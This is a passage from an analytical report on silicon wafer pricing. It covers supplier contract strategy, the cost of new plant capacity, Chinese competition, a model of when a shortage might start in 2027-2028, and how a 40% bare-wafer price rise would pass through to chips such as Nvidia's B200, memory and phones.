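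Hsu's and Lee's accounts may differ because they meant different kinds of contract. Under annual frameworks like those NSIG described, a chip maker can agree to a higher price for 2027 without committing to minimum volumes for five years. Hsu did not say how long the contracts under discussion were. If many were for a year or two, contract prices could be rising even though producers expected no wave of long agreements like the one in 2021.

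GlobalWafers also has more reason than SUMCO to sign long-term agreements. It has a growing American plant to pay for and customers who want wafers made nearby, so a long commitment is valuable to it even at a moderate price. SUMCO plans no large expansion and is reportedly still extending old agreements, so it needs new commitments less and has more reason to wait for better terms. Lee's report that no deals are imminent also fits the anonymous Korean compilation, which put SUMCO's next agreements in 2027 or later.

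Waiting can also be a sign of confidence. Imagine that a supplier can sell wafers for $115 each under a five-year agreement, or for $100 each for one year and then sign for the other four years. If it expects to get $140 after a shortage and $90 if no shortage comes, waiting pays when

100 + 4 × [140p + 90(1 − p)] > 5 × 115

where p is the chance of a shortage. This gives p > 0.575, so a supplier should refuse the $115 only if it thinks a shortage is more likely than not.

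The customer faces the same choice as the supplier. With these prices, a supplier that put the chance of a shortage at 80% would want at least $124 a wafer, while a customer that put it at 40% would pay no more than $108. They would not sign a contract, even though both expected prices to rise. A customer might pay the supplier's minimum only if it badly feared running out of wafers.

Hsu and Lee could therefore both be right about the direction of prices. Lee's report is harder to reconcile with a 40% increase. If SUMCO's customers had been offering 40% more for several years, SUMCO would have had a much better chance of covering its depreciation, and prices would probably no longer have looked too low. Most likely, large customers were offering SUMCO increases of much less than 40% in November. Some smaller buyers, or buyers of wafers in especially short supply, could still have been paying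 40% more elsewhere.

SUMCO's position, like Hsu's remarks, serves the company's interests, because calling prices inadequate encourages customers to offer more. But it is a little more informative than her remarks, because a large increase would have been good news for SUMCO to share with its shareholders if it had already won one.

### Other forecasts for wafer prices

The Swiss bank UBS estimated in September that 12-inch wafer prices would have to rise about 35% by 2028 for new capacity to earn its cost of capital, according to *SILTRONIC profitiert vom drohenden Wafer-Engpass* (2026). The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders require for financing a plant. If prices cover a plant's running costs but not its cost of capital, the owner keeps the plant running but does not build another.

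UBS's figure is therefore the price that would justify building new plants, which customers may not pay. For years before 2017, prices were too low to justify new plants. The 35% is a useful guide to the market price only if demand outgrows existing capacity and customers need more to be built.

Morningstar's forecast for SUMCO was much lower. Lee expected the company's sales to grow 8.4% a year over five years, or about 50% in total. That was slightly slower than the market, because Lee expected SUMCO to lose share to GlobalWafers and newer Chinese producers. If SUMCO's volume grew 5% a year, its average price would need to rise only about 3% a year to meet that forecast. With the same volume growth, a lasting 30% increase in its average price would lift sales growth to nearly 11% a year.

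The next table applies these figures to a wafer that costs $100 in 2026. It also includes analysts' forecast for GlobalWafers from the time of its fundraising. UBS gave no figure for 2027, so the table spreads its increase evenly over two years.

| Basis | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecast for GlobalWafers' average 12-inch price | $133 | $182 |
| UBS's price for new capacity | $116 | $135 |
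| Morningstar's sales forecast for SUMCO, with volume up 5% a year | $103 | $107 |

The last row is the least certain because it depends on the assumed volume and Lee forecast total sales in yen, which include smaller wafers. Even so, the differences are too large for definitions alone to explain. The analysts following GlobalWafers expected prices to rise far above what UBS thought new plants would need, while Lee's forecast implied little or no lasting increase at SUMCO.

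UBS's estimate is close to the September survey's if the survey's increases take effect gradually. If polished wafers rose 40% and epitaxial wafers 20%, the average price of an even mix would rise 30% once every contract had changed. That is slightly below UBS's 35%, but with so many older agreements still in force, customers would probably not all be paying the 30% increase before 2028.

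## How much new supply can arrive in 2027 and 2028

Wafer makers can add little supply in 2027 beyond what their existing plants can produce. If a company approved a plant on a new site in December 2026, the plant would probably ship its first wafers in late 2028 and reach full output around 2030. Producers might build in response to higher prices in 2027 contracts, but the extra wafers would come too late to hold those prices down.

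### Why a new plant takes years

Adding wafer capacity usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Gao Chengyuan, an industry consultant quoted by 王一鸣 (2026) in *AI催热半导体硅片赛道 国产替代进程提速*. A plant on a new site takes longer to reach full output. When SUMCO announced its Saga plant in 2021, it planned to start building in 2022, open the first stage in the second half of 2023 and finish in 2025, according to *Sumco the leader of silicon wafers plans to invest 10 billion yuan*. That schedule allowed about two years to the first wafers and four to full output.

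Part of the delay comes from waiting for equipment. SemiWiki reported that during the last shortage, SUMCO and GlobalWafers both said they could not add supply immediately because they lacked key tools, and that they expected output to start rising only in 2023. Few companies make crystal pullers and polishing machines good enough for 12-inch wafers, so the wait gets longer when several wafer makers order at the same time.

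Customers then have to approve the wafers. A chip maker runs trial batches on samples from the new line, checks how many chips work, and increases its orders in steps. NSIG's estimate of one to two years applies to a new supplier. Customers usually approve a familiar supplier's new plant faster, but not immediately. Siltronic opened its Singapore plant in mid-2024 and began depreciating it only in 2025, after customers had approved its wafers.

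### The price that would pay for a new plant

In 2022 GlobalWafers announced a plant in Texas that would cost about $5 billion and eventually make up to 1.2 million wafers a month, or roughly $4,200 for each wafer of monthly output. By the time the plant opened in May 2025, GlobalWafers had raised its planned American investment to $7.5 billion. If nearly all of that is for Texas and the target is still 1.2 million, the cost is now about $6,250 per wafer of monthly output. Chinese plants are cheaper. Xi'an Eswin budgeted about 12.5 billion yuan for a second plant making 500,000 wafers a month, or around $3,500 per wafer of monthly output.

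These figures give a rough idea of the price a new plant needs. SUMCO's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were 26.9% of its sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr. A wafer sold for $100 therefore costs SUMCO about $73 to make and sell, before it pays anything towards the plant. At $4,200 to $6,250 per wafer of monthly output, a new plant costs $350 to $520 per wafer of yearly output. To recover that over ten years with an 8% return, the owner has to earn 14.9% of it every year:

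$73 + 0.149 × $350 ≈ $125

$73 + 0.149 × $520 ≈ $150

The price would have to rise by 25 to 50%, a range that includes UBS's estimate of 35%. The calculation assumes the plant runs at full capacity from its first day. If it ran at 80% of capacity, the capital cost per wafer would be a quarter higher and the price would have to reach about $138 to $170.

Extending an existing plant is cheaper because the company already has the land, power supply and often the building. If that saved 30% of the cost, the price needed would fall to between about $110 and $127. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Shin-Etsu plans to add capacity only at its existing plants and has ruled out new sites because of higher costs. SUMCO considers even expanding its 12-inch capacity uneconomic at current prices. It told investors in the summer that it would not restart projects on new sites unless wafer prices rose significantly.

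SUMCO's accounts support this, though producers have an obvious interest in saying it while they negotiate. The company expected to break even in the third quarter with earnings before depreciation at 28.6% of sales, so depreciation on its existing plants takes up more than a quarter of its revenue. According to Alpha Spread's *Sumco Corp*, management expected depreciation to rise further in 2026.

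Past losses have made producers more cautious. Morningstar thinks SUMCO has become too conservative since its overexpansion before the financial crisis. According to Envalith, SUMCO lists both building too much and building too little among its business risks. Building too much has cost it far more, most recently after the agreements of 2021 and 2022.

A 40% price rise would justify many new plants if it lasted. But a plant approved in 2027 would sell most of its wafers in the 2030s, so its owner cares much more about prices in that decade than about the price in a one-year contract. Long-term agreements and customer finance can reduce the owner's exposure to a fall in prices, as Micron's $500 million does for GlobalWafers. If producers sign few such agreements, even a sharp price rise in 2027 may lead to little construction.

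### Capacity that is already opening

Most of the new supply for 2027 and 2028 will come from projects that companies approved during or soon after the pandemic shortage. The table lists the main projects whose size is known or can be estimated. The figures for SK Siltron and SUMCO are estimates, calculated by dividing each project's cost by $4,200 to $6,250.

| Producer and site | Status | 12-inch wafers a month |
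|---|---|---|
| GlobalWafers, Texas | Large volumes from 2027 | Up to 1.2 million when complete |
| SK Siltron, Gumi, South Korea | Shipping since July 2026 | About 250,000–370,000 |
| SUMCO, Saga, Japan | First stage planned for late 2023, full output for 2025 | About 290,000–430,000 |
| Xi'an Eswin, China | Output passed one million in June 2026 | Over 1 million |
| NSIG, China | Upgrading its plants | 850,000 at the end of 2025 |

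SK Siltron's expansion is the clearest addition to supply for memory makers. It cost 2.3 trillion won (about $1.54 billion) and makes wafers for advanced memory chips, according to *SK Siltron begins 300mm wafer production at KRW2.3 trillion Gumi plant* (Wang, 2026). *SK Siltron to bring new 300mm wafer capacity online* (Wang, 2026) reported that just before it opened, capacity from the last round of expansion was still holding wafer prices down.

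GlobalWafers' Texas plant will take years to reach its full size. The company expects meaningful growth in revenue and prepayments from 2027 as its new capacity fills up, according to Quartr. A Taiwanese broker cited by SETN also expects output at the company's Italian plant to recover gradually after the fire.

Siltronic can increase output in Singapore without constructing another building, because it slowed down installing equipment there when demand fell short. Shin-Etsu's extensions will probably add supply in smaller steps. According to DIGITIMES, SUMCO planned to stop making small wafers at its Miyazaki plant by the end of 2026, use the site only for growing crystals, and move affected workers to 12-inch production.

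Established producers have little spare capacity on their existing lines. 王一鸣 reports chairwoman Doris Hsu as saying that GlobalWafers' 12-inch lines were already full in May 2026. Schilling, in *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt*, reports full use at Formosa Sumco and says SUMCO as a whole expected to be full in the fourth quarter. "Full" doesn't mean the same thing in all these statements. A company can fill its crystal pullers while some of its polishing machines stand idle, or run out of capacity for advanced wafers while it still has room for older grades.

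The table's projects could together add about a million wafers a month between late 2026 and the end of 2028, assuming about 300,000 each from Texas and Gumi and 300,000 to 400,000 from China. If 12-inch wafers made up 76% of the total wafer area shipped in the third quarter of 2026, the industry shipped roughly 8.7 million of them a month, and the projects would increase supply by about 5% a year.

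### Can Chinese wafers fill the gap?

Chinese producers are adding capacity faster than anyone else. Xi'an Eswin had capacity for a little over 850,000 wafers a month, and six months later its monthly output passed one million. Leon Micro, based in Hangzhou, is still expanding its 12-inch production, according to 中财网, but it makes relatively few of the polished wafers that memory makers need. It sold 203 million yuan of 12-inch polished wafers in the first half of 2026, which is only about 80,000 wafers a month at Xi'an Eswin's 2024 average price of 415 yuan. Shanghai Hejing, a smaller company, is adding capacity for 60,000 epitaxial wafers a month in Zhengzhou.

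Low prices have not stopped this expansion. China's seven listed wafer makers lost a combined 2.4 billion yuan or so in the first quarter of 2026, according to 王一鸣. In June NSIG announced that it and a shareholder would put 11.45 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) into the subsidiary that makes its 12-inch wafers. 王一鸣 says the money is for upgrading capacity, while DIGITIMES's *China wafer champion turns to US$1.6B overhaul to stop losses* (2026) describes it as a restructuring to reduce losses. The money may serve both purposes, so counting all of it as spending on new capacity could overstate future supply.

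Li Wei, a director and executive vice-president of NSIG, told 王一鸣 that Chinese producers could meet the technical requirements for over 80% of the wafers used worldwide, and that NSIG already sold to customers in North America, Europe and Asia. He acknowledged that Chinese companies had not reached the standard for the most advanced wafers and lacked long, stable supply relationships with many leading foundries.

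Li is promoting his own industry, but his admission fits the other evidence. Xi'an Eswin sells to TSMC and Micron, yet much of its revenue comes from test wafers. A chip maker can buy a supplier's test wafers for years without approving its prime wafers for HBM or a leading logic chip. Sales to Micron therefore don't show that Xi'an Eswin could replace SUMCO or Shin-Etsu in Micron's most advanced products.

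Test wafers explain some of the roughly 40% gap between Xi'an Eswin's average price in 2024 and the world average, so the size of the Chinese discount is also uncertain. In May 2026 the company said its prices were still low and about the same as in 2025. One Chinese producer had told customers that all its epitaxial wafers would cost 15% more, though most of the domestic market had not followed. A Chinese sales manager told 王一鸣 that some large customers had fixed their 2026 prices at the end of 2025, so those prices could not change until the next round of talks.

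Trade restrictions also limit where Chinese companies can sell their wafers. Li said geopolitics had slowed these companies' expansion abroad, and that they still depended on foreign suppliers for some equipment and materials. A chip maker in the United States or South Korea may avoid Chinese suppliers even if their wafers pass every test, because a new tariff or export rule could cut off the supply.

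But Chinese wafers can ease a shortage elsewhere even if they are all used in China. Domestic producers supplied about 15 to 20% of the 12-inch wafers used in mainland China in 2025, and 王一鸣 reports a forecast of 25 to 30% for 2026. If their share rises by ten percentage points, Chinese chip plants will need 100,000 fewer foreign wafers for every million they use. SUMCO, Shin-Etsu and other foreign suppliers can then sell those wafers in South Korea, Taiwan or the United States, if their lines can make the grades customers there want.

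This substitution works best for older logic chips and ordinary memory. It would help less with HBM, wafer bonding and leading-edge logic, where customers demand flatter and cleaner wafers. Advanced polished wafers could therefore be scarce while Chinese producers were still cutting prices to sell simpler ones. SUMCO's chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, has already complained of intense Chinese price competition in 8-inch wafers.

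### A shortage in the second half of 2027?

In October 2026, institutional analysts cited by 三立新聞網 predicted that demand would exceed supply in the second half of 2027. They noted that the large producers were holding back on adding capacity. Whether they are right depends mostly on how fast demand grows and how much unused capacity remained in late 2026.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose the industry could have made 5% more 12-inch wafers than it shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and that capacity grows 5% a year. If demand grows at a yearly rate g, it catches up with capacity after t years, where

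t = ln(1.05) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ 1.05)

With g at 10%, t is just over one year, so the shortage would start in about September 2027. The next table shows the result for other growth rates and for 10% spare capacity instead of 5%.

| Yearly growth in demand | Shortage starts, 5% spare | Shortage starts, 10% spare |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | Early 2030 | 2033 |
| 8% | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 10% | September 2027 | September 2028 |
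| 13.4% | April 2027 | November 2027 |

The top row uses the growth rate in SEMI's October 2025 forecast, and the bottom row assumes that shipments keep growing as they did in the year to the third quarter of 2026. For the analysts' date to be right, shipments would have to grow about 10% a year if little capacity is idle, and faster if more is idle.

SUMCO's forecast of nearly 10 million wafers a month by 2028 gives a similar date. Demand was 8.7 million in the third quarter and would have to grow about 8% a year to reach the forecast level by the middle of 2028, or 11% a year to reach it by the start. With 5% spare capacity, the shortage would begin between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028. The second half of 2027 is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it depends on growth staying well above the rate SEMI expected a year earlier.

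Changes in chip makers' wafer stocks could move the date of the shortage by more than a year. If they added 15 days' supply over six months, the extra orders would exceed the 5% spare capacity in the model, and wafers would run short almost at once. If they had already built up those stocks by the autumn of 2026, orders would then fall back, and the shortage could disappear from the forecast.

New chip plants are the main reason to expect lasting growth in wafer demand. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) attributes a significant expansion of 12-inch chip plants partly to demand for advanced logic and memory chips. Chip makers start buying more wafers after they install and test new equipment, so much of their 2026 equipment spending should raise wafer demand in 2027. Delays at these plants would postpone the shortage, while another accident like the Italian fire, or export rules that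 kept Chinese wafers out of more factories, would bring it forward.

A cut in spending on AI data centres would do the most to prevent the forecast price rise, because these centres account for most of the growth in demand for 12-inch wafers. A deeper slump in PC and phone sales would also free wafers for servers. Supply could grow if producers restarted idle equipment or if Chinese companies won approval for more memory products than their rivals expect.

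Five Taiwanese brokers still expected wafer prices to rise by only 10 to 20% in 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *環球晶跌逾6成還有戲？* (2026), published in early November. Their forecasts fit a market that tightens during the year better than one in which customers are already desperate for wafers in January. SUMCO expects demand to exceed supply until 2028, HardverFokusz.hu reports. If a shortage begins in late 2027, it could easily last longer than SUMCO expects, because neither SUMCO nor Shin-Etsu plans a plant on a new site that could end it.

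## What a 40% rise would cost chip makers and buyers

A 40% rise in bare wafer prices would add about $13 to an AI accelerator that costs around $6,400 to make, and about three cents to an ordinary memory chip. These increases are small because most of what a chip buyer pays goes on factories, machines, design and profit, not the bare wafer.

Headlines about wafer prices are easy to confuse because they use "wafer" for both bare silicon wafers and the processed wafers that foundries sell. TweakTown reported that silicon wafer prices could rise over 40%. Two months later, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) covered processed wafers, so its lower figure was not a cut to the earlier forecast. A 40% rise would add about $38 to a bare wafer at the 2025 average price of $96, while a 20% rise would add $4,000 to a $20,000 processed wafer.

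### Bare wafers in the cost of processed ones

The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and $17,500 for a 5-nanometre one. An extra $38 is about 0.2% of either price. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) also gives $20,000 for 3 nanometres and mentions rumours of $30,000 or more for the newer 2-nanometre process. At that price, the share would be even smaller.

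The $38 figure doesn't quite fit advanced logic chips, which need high-grade epitaxial wafers. These cost more than the average wafer, but the September survey forecast that their prices would rise by only 15–25%. If such a wafer costs $200 and its price rises 25%, TSMC pays $50 more, or 0.25% of the price of a processed 3-nanometre wafer.

Memory makers sell chips instead of processed wafers, so the comparison takes an extra step. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles the industry's sales figures, forecast in December that memory sales would reach $1.02 trillion in 2026, up 344.8%, as reported in 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元* (2026). Wafer makers were shipping 12-inch wafers at a rate of roughly 100 million a year in the middle of 2026. If memory makers used 40% of them, which is an assumption, each wafer brought in about $25,000:

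$1.02 trillion ÷ 40 million ≈ $25,500

Even if memory makers had used every 12-inch wafer in the world, their sales would be over $10,000 per wafer. Based on these numbers, a wafer of memory chips now sells for more than TSMC charges for a 3-nanometre wafer. An extra $38 would be 0.15% of that price.

In a shortage, a memory wafer sells for much more than it costs to make. The same calculation for 2025, when memory sales were about $229 billion, gives sales of $6,400 per wafer. If half of that covered production, a processed memory wafer cost about $3,200 to make, and an extra $38 would raise that cost by 1.2%. This is probably the fairest measure of the effect on a memory maker's costs, though it rests on two assumptions.

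### The added cost per chip

Nvidia's B200, an AI accelerator from the generation before Vera Rubin, has two processor chips of about 800 mm² each. About 64 chips of that size fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI considers 60% the most likely share of working chips. One wafer therefore supplies about 19 accelerators, so an extra $38 per wafer adds about $2 to the cost of each.

Under the earlier HBM assumptions, a 36 GB stack uses 0.043 of a wafer, counting failed chips and stacks, so the increase also adds about $1.60 to the cost of each stack. For the B200's 192 GB, that comes to nearly $9. Its silicon interposer adds another $2.50, bringing the total to about $13.

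Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the HBM at $2,900, the packaging at $1,100 and the processor chips at less than 15% of the total. The extra $13 is 0.2% of the production cost. The extra cost would be about $17 if a fifth of the finished packages failed, because the processor and memory chips in a failed package are usually lost too.

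If ordinary DRAM such as DDR5 needs a third as much wafer area per gigabyte as HBM, one wafer yields about 2,500 GB, or 1,250 chips of 2 GB each. The next table compares one of these chips with a cheap power-management chip made on an older process. The power chip's size and price are assumptions.

| Product | Basis | Added cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 accelerator | 0.35 of a wafer, including HBM and interposer | $13 | 0.2% of $6,400 production cost |
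| HBM stack, 36 GB | 0.043 of a wafer | $1.60 | 0.3% of price at $15 per GB |
| DRAM chip, 2 GB | 1,250 good chips per wafer | 3 cents | 0.15% of price at $25,500 per wafer |
| Power chip, 4 mm² | 15,000 good chips per wafer | 0.25 cents | 0.6% of a 40-cent price |

A 40% increase in the B200's production cost would be about $2,560. Each B200 uses 0.35 of a wafer, so the price of a bare wafer would have to rise by more than $7,000 to cause that increase on its own.

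Companies might add their usual margins when they pass on the higher cost. If chip makers have a gross margin of 60%, they charge 2.5 times their production cost. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's margin on the B200 at about 80%, so Nvidia charges five times what the module costs it, or roughly $32,000. If the chip makers and Nvidia kept the same percentage margins, the $13 would grow to about $165, which is still only 0.5% of the selling price.

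### The total for the industry

SEMI puts the wafer industry's 2025 revenue at $11.4 billion. If wafers of every size and type had cost 40% more, chip makers would have paid an extra $4.6 billion. That is about 0.25% of the $1.803 trillion in world chip sales that WSTS forecasts for 2026. TechInsights reports wafer revenue of $13.4 billion, which would raise the extra cost to $5.4 billion, or 0.3% of chip sales.

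Chip sales came to $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). At that rate, the industry takes in $4.6 billion in less than a day.

The full-year sales forecast is plausible. First-half sales were $702 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). After third-quarter sales are added, reaching the forecast would take about $583 billion in the fourth quarter. That is 13% more than in the third quarter, when sales grew 24%. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast a lower total of $1.555 trillion, and WSTS itself calculated $1.655 trillion in *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). Using Gartner's figure raises the share only to 0.29%.

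The added cost in 2027 should be well below $4.6 billion, because 中财网's summary of the survey applies the 40% rise only to new contracts for 12-inch polished wafers. Suppose 12-inch wafers bring in 80% of wafer revenue, or $9.1 billion, split evenly between polished wafers, whose prices rise 40%, and epitaxial wafers, whose prices rise 20%. If every customer signed a new contract, the added cost would be $2.7 billion. If 30% of this spending moved to new contracts and prices for the rest rose 5%, it would be about $1.1 billion.

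Growing volume would raise the cost. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the industry would ship about 15,000 MSI a year, and a 40% increase on all of it would cost $5.3 billion. But chip sales are growing much faster, and WSTS expects them to reach $2.599 trillion in 2027. If chip makers bought 15,000 MSI that year at 40% above the 2025 price, they would spend about $18.5 billion on wafers, or 0.7% of their sales, compared with 1.4% in 2025, after three years of glut.

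This helps explain why large customers might agree to such an increase. A 40% rise would move a wafer maker with SUMCO's depreciation from losses to a healthy profit, but it would barely show in a memory maker's 2026 accounts.

### Who would pay

Memory makers would probably absorb most of the increase. They are already charging as much as buyers will pay while memory is scarce, and slightly higher wafer costs wouldn't let them charge more or give them a reason to produce less. If they bought 40 million wafers at an extra $38 each, they would spend $1.5 billion more, about 0.15% of their sales. The same increase would hurt much more in a glut, because it would be a larger share of sales (0.6% at 2025 sales per wafer) and some memory makers would already be losing money.

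TSMC could absorb the increase too. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC sold about 3.4 million wafers on its 3- and 5-nanometre processes in 2025, for $63.5 billion. An extra $38 per wafer would have cost it about $130 million.

Companies that sell cheap chips made on older processes are more exposed. TechSpot reports that Taiwanese chip designers, which pay foundries to make their chips, expect foundry prices to rise by 10% to more than 20% in 2027. If they can't pass this on, their gross margins could fall by 4 to 5 percentage points. Taking the middle of those ranges, a 15% increase that costs 4.5 points of margin implies that foundry bills take up about 30% of the designers' revenue:

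0.045 ÷ 0.15 = 0.30

Suppose a designer pays $2,000 for a 12-inch wafer on an older process. If the foundry passes on an extra $38 for the bare wafer, the designer's wafer price rises 1.9% and its margin falls by about 0.6 points. As a share of the selling price, this loss is roughly 15 times the effect on a B200. It is still small, but a designer that earns a few cents on each chip would notice it, especially with other costs rising. Chen's August report on chip materials lists helium, electronic-grade chemicals and packaging materials alongside wafers.

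These designers also have the least power to raise prices. TechSpot reports that low-end chips are the hardest to reprice, and that some firms would drop products or leave markets if customers refused to share the cost. They would then use their foundry capacity for more valuable chips. A small increase in cost could therefore cause some buyers to lose a part instead of paying more for it.

The forecast doesn't cover many of the cheapest chips, because foundries make them on 8-inch wafers. Others may use cheaper 12-inch wafers from Chinese suppliers, for which a 40% increase would add less than $38 per wafer.

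### Larger increases from foundries and memory makers

TSMC planned to raise its prices by 5 to 10% in 2027, depending on the process, according to *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. The increases cover both advanced processes and older ones such as 28, 16 and 12 nanometres. Negotiations with customers began in June and ended in July, two months before the wafer survey.

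TSMC's increase would be $1,000 to $2,000 on a $20,000 wafer, and the extra $38 for the bare wafer would account for 2 to 4% of that. Sohail attributes the increase to the cost of materials, equipment and new plants abroad, and bare wafers can be only a small part of that cost. A TSMC spokesperson called the company's pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", which suggests that TSMC also considered what its customers were willing to pay.

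Epoch AI's B200 estimate uses a price of $17,000 per processed wafer. A 10% increase in that price would add almost $90 to the cost of each accelerator, compared with $2 from a 40% increase in the price of the bare wafer for its processor. At 2025 sales levels, TSMC would bring in an extra $3.2 to $6.4 billion by raising prices 5 to 10% on its 3- and 5-nanometre wafers. It could therefore collect as much from those wafers as bare-wafer makers would from a 40% increase on every wafer they sell worldwide.

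On older processes, the cost of bare wafers could account for more of the foundries' price increases. If a processed wafer costs $2,000 and its price rises by 10 to 20%, the foundry charges $200 to $400 more. An extra $38 for the bare wafer would be roughly a tenth to a fifth of that increase. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) lists raw-material costs as one reason for higher prices on older 12-inch processes.

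Tight foundry capacity is probably the bigger reason. TrendForce expects foundry prices to rise 5 to 20% in 2027, according to TechSpot, with the sharpest increases for 8-inch wafers. The September survey covered only 12-inch wafers, so the increases it forecast can't explain those for 8-inch wafers. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* reports that TSMC and Samsung had been cutting 8-inch capacity since the second half of 2025 while AI servers needed more power chips, which better explains the increases. By May 2026, foundries were passing higher prices on to customers.

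Memory prices have moved on another scale. If the number of memory bits sold grows by about 20% in 2026, as Micron expects for DRAM, a 345% increase in sales means that the average price per bit rises to 3.7 times its 2025 level:

4.45 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 3.7

Gartner expects memory to account for 54% of chip revenue in 2026, up from 27% in 2025. Part of this increase comes from selling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which costs more per bit.

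The 12 GB of DRAM in a phone would have cost about $30 in 2025 and about $120 in 2026, based on the average sales per memory wafer calculated above and 2,500 GB per wafer. These figures are rough because the average includes flash and HBM. The forecast rise in bare wafer prices would add 18 cents.

The added cost is still small for all the chips in a phone together. If they total 20 square centimetres of silicon, including memory, and 80% of the chips made work, the phone uses about 3.5% of a 12-inch wafer, and the increase adds $1.36. Even if margins along the supply chain tripled that to about $4, it would be 1% of the price of a $400 phone.

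Memory adds far more to the cost of a phone than wafers do. On the estimates above, DRAM alone would add about $90 in 2026, more than 60 times as much as the bare wafers for all the phone's chips. EconoTimes reports that WSTS raised its forecast for chip sales mainly because of demand for memory in AI infrastructure. The new wafer contracts apply only from 2027, so they can't have caused an increase in 2026.

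Expensive memory also makes it harder for suppliers to raise other prices. TrendForce reported in June that consumer electronics companies expected weaker sales because of memory costs, and that many foundry customers were trying to postpone price increases planned for the second half of the year. A phone maker that has just paid several times more for memory may resist paying even a few cents more for a display chip.

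### When a missing wafer costs more than an expensive one

A chip maker that runs out of bare wafers loses the sales from the chips it would have made on them. For a memory maker in 2026, that is about $25,000 per wafer. Even if it saved $3,000 in materials and energy by not processing the wafer, it would still lose $22,000. Paying 40% more for a year's wafers would cost memory makers about as much as the revenue from half a day's production.

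More money is at stake further down the supply chain. One wafer of B200 processor chips goes into accelerators that sell for about $600,000 in total. Those accelerators also need HBM and packaging, so an extra logic wafer is worth that much only if Nvidia has enough of both. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI accelerators used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, but only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity. A shortage of polished wafers would therefore affect AI companies mainly through memory.

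Memory makers could protect HBM by taking wafers away from ordinary DRAM. If they did, a shortfall of 100,000 wafers a month, about 3% of what they use on the assumptions above, would cut ordinary DRAM output by 250 million GB a month, enough for about 21 million phones with 12 GB each. A 40% price increase would add $38 a wafer, or less than $4 million a month for 100,000 wafers.

Buyers of other electronics would pay for such a shortage through higher memory prices, and memory makers as a group might earn more. Cheap phones would be affected most, since memory is a large part of their cost. TrendForce found that foundries were making similar choices, giving more of their capacity to power chips and AI products and less to camera sensors and display drivers.

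The highest bidder does not always get the supply. TechSpot, citing the Chinese site Kuai Keji (快科技), reports that TSMC now considers customers' finances and the progress of their data centres when it allocates capacity, and demands cash for orders above a credit limit. If wafers are short, wafer makers could likewise favour customers with long-term agreements, which would give chip makers a reason to sign them even at prices they considered high.

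A chip maker with 45 days' supply of wafers in stock could keep running for 450 days if it received 10% fewer wafers than it uses, but for only 150 days if it lost a supplier that provided 30% of them. Approving a new source of high-grade wafers takes longer than 150 days, so in the second case the company would have to get the missing wafers from suppliers it had already approved or stop some of its production lines.
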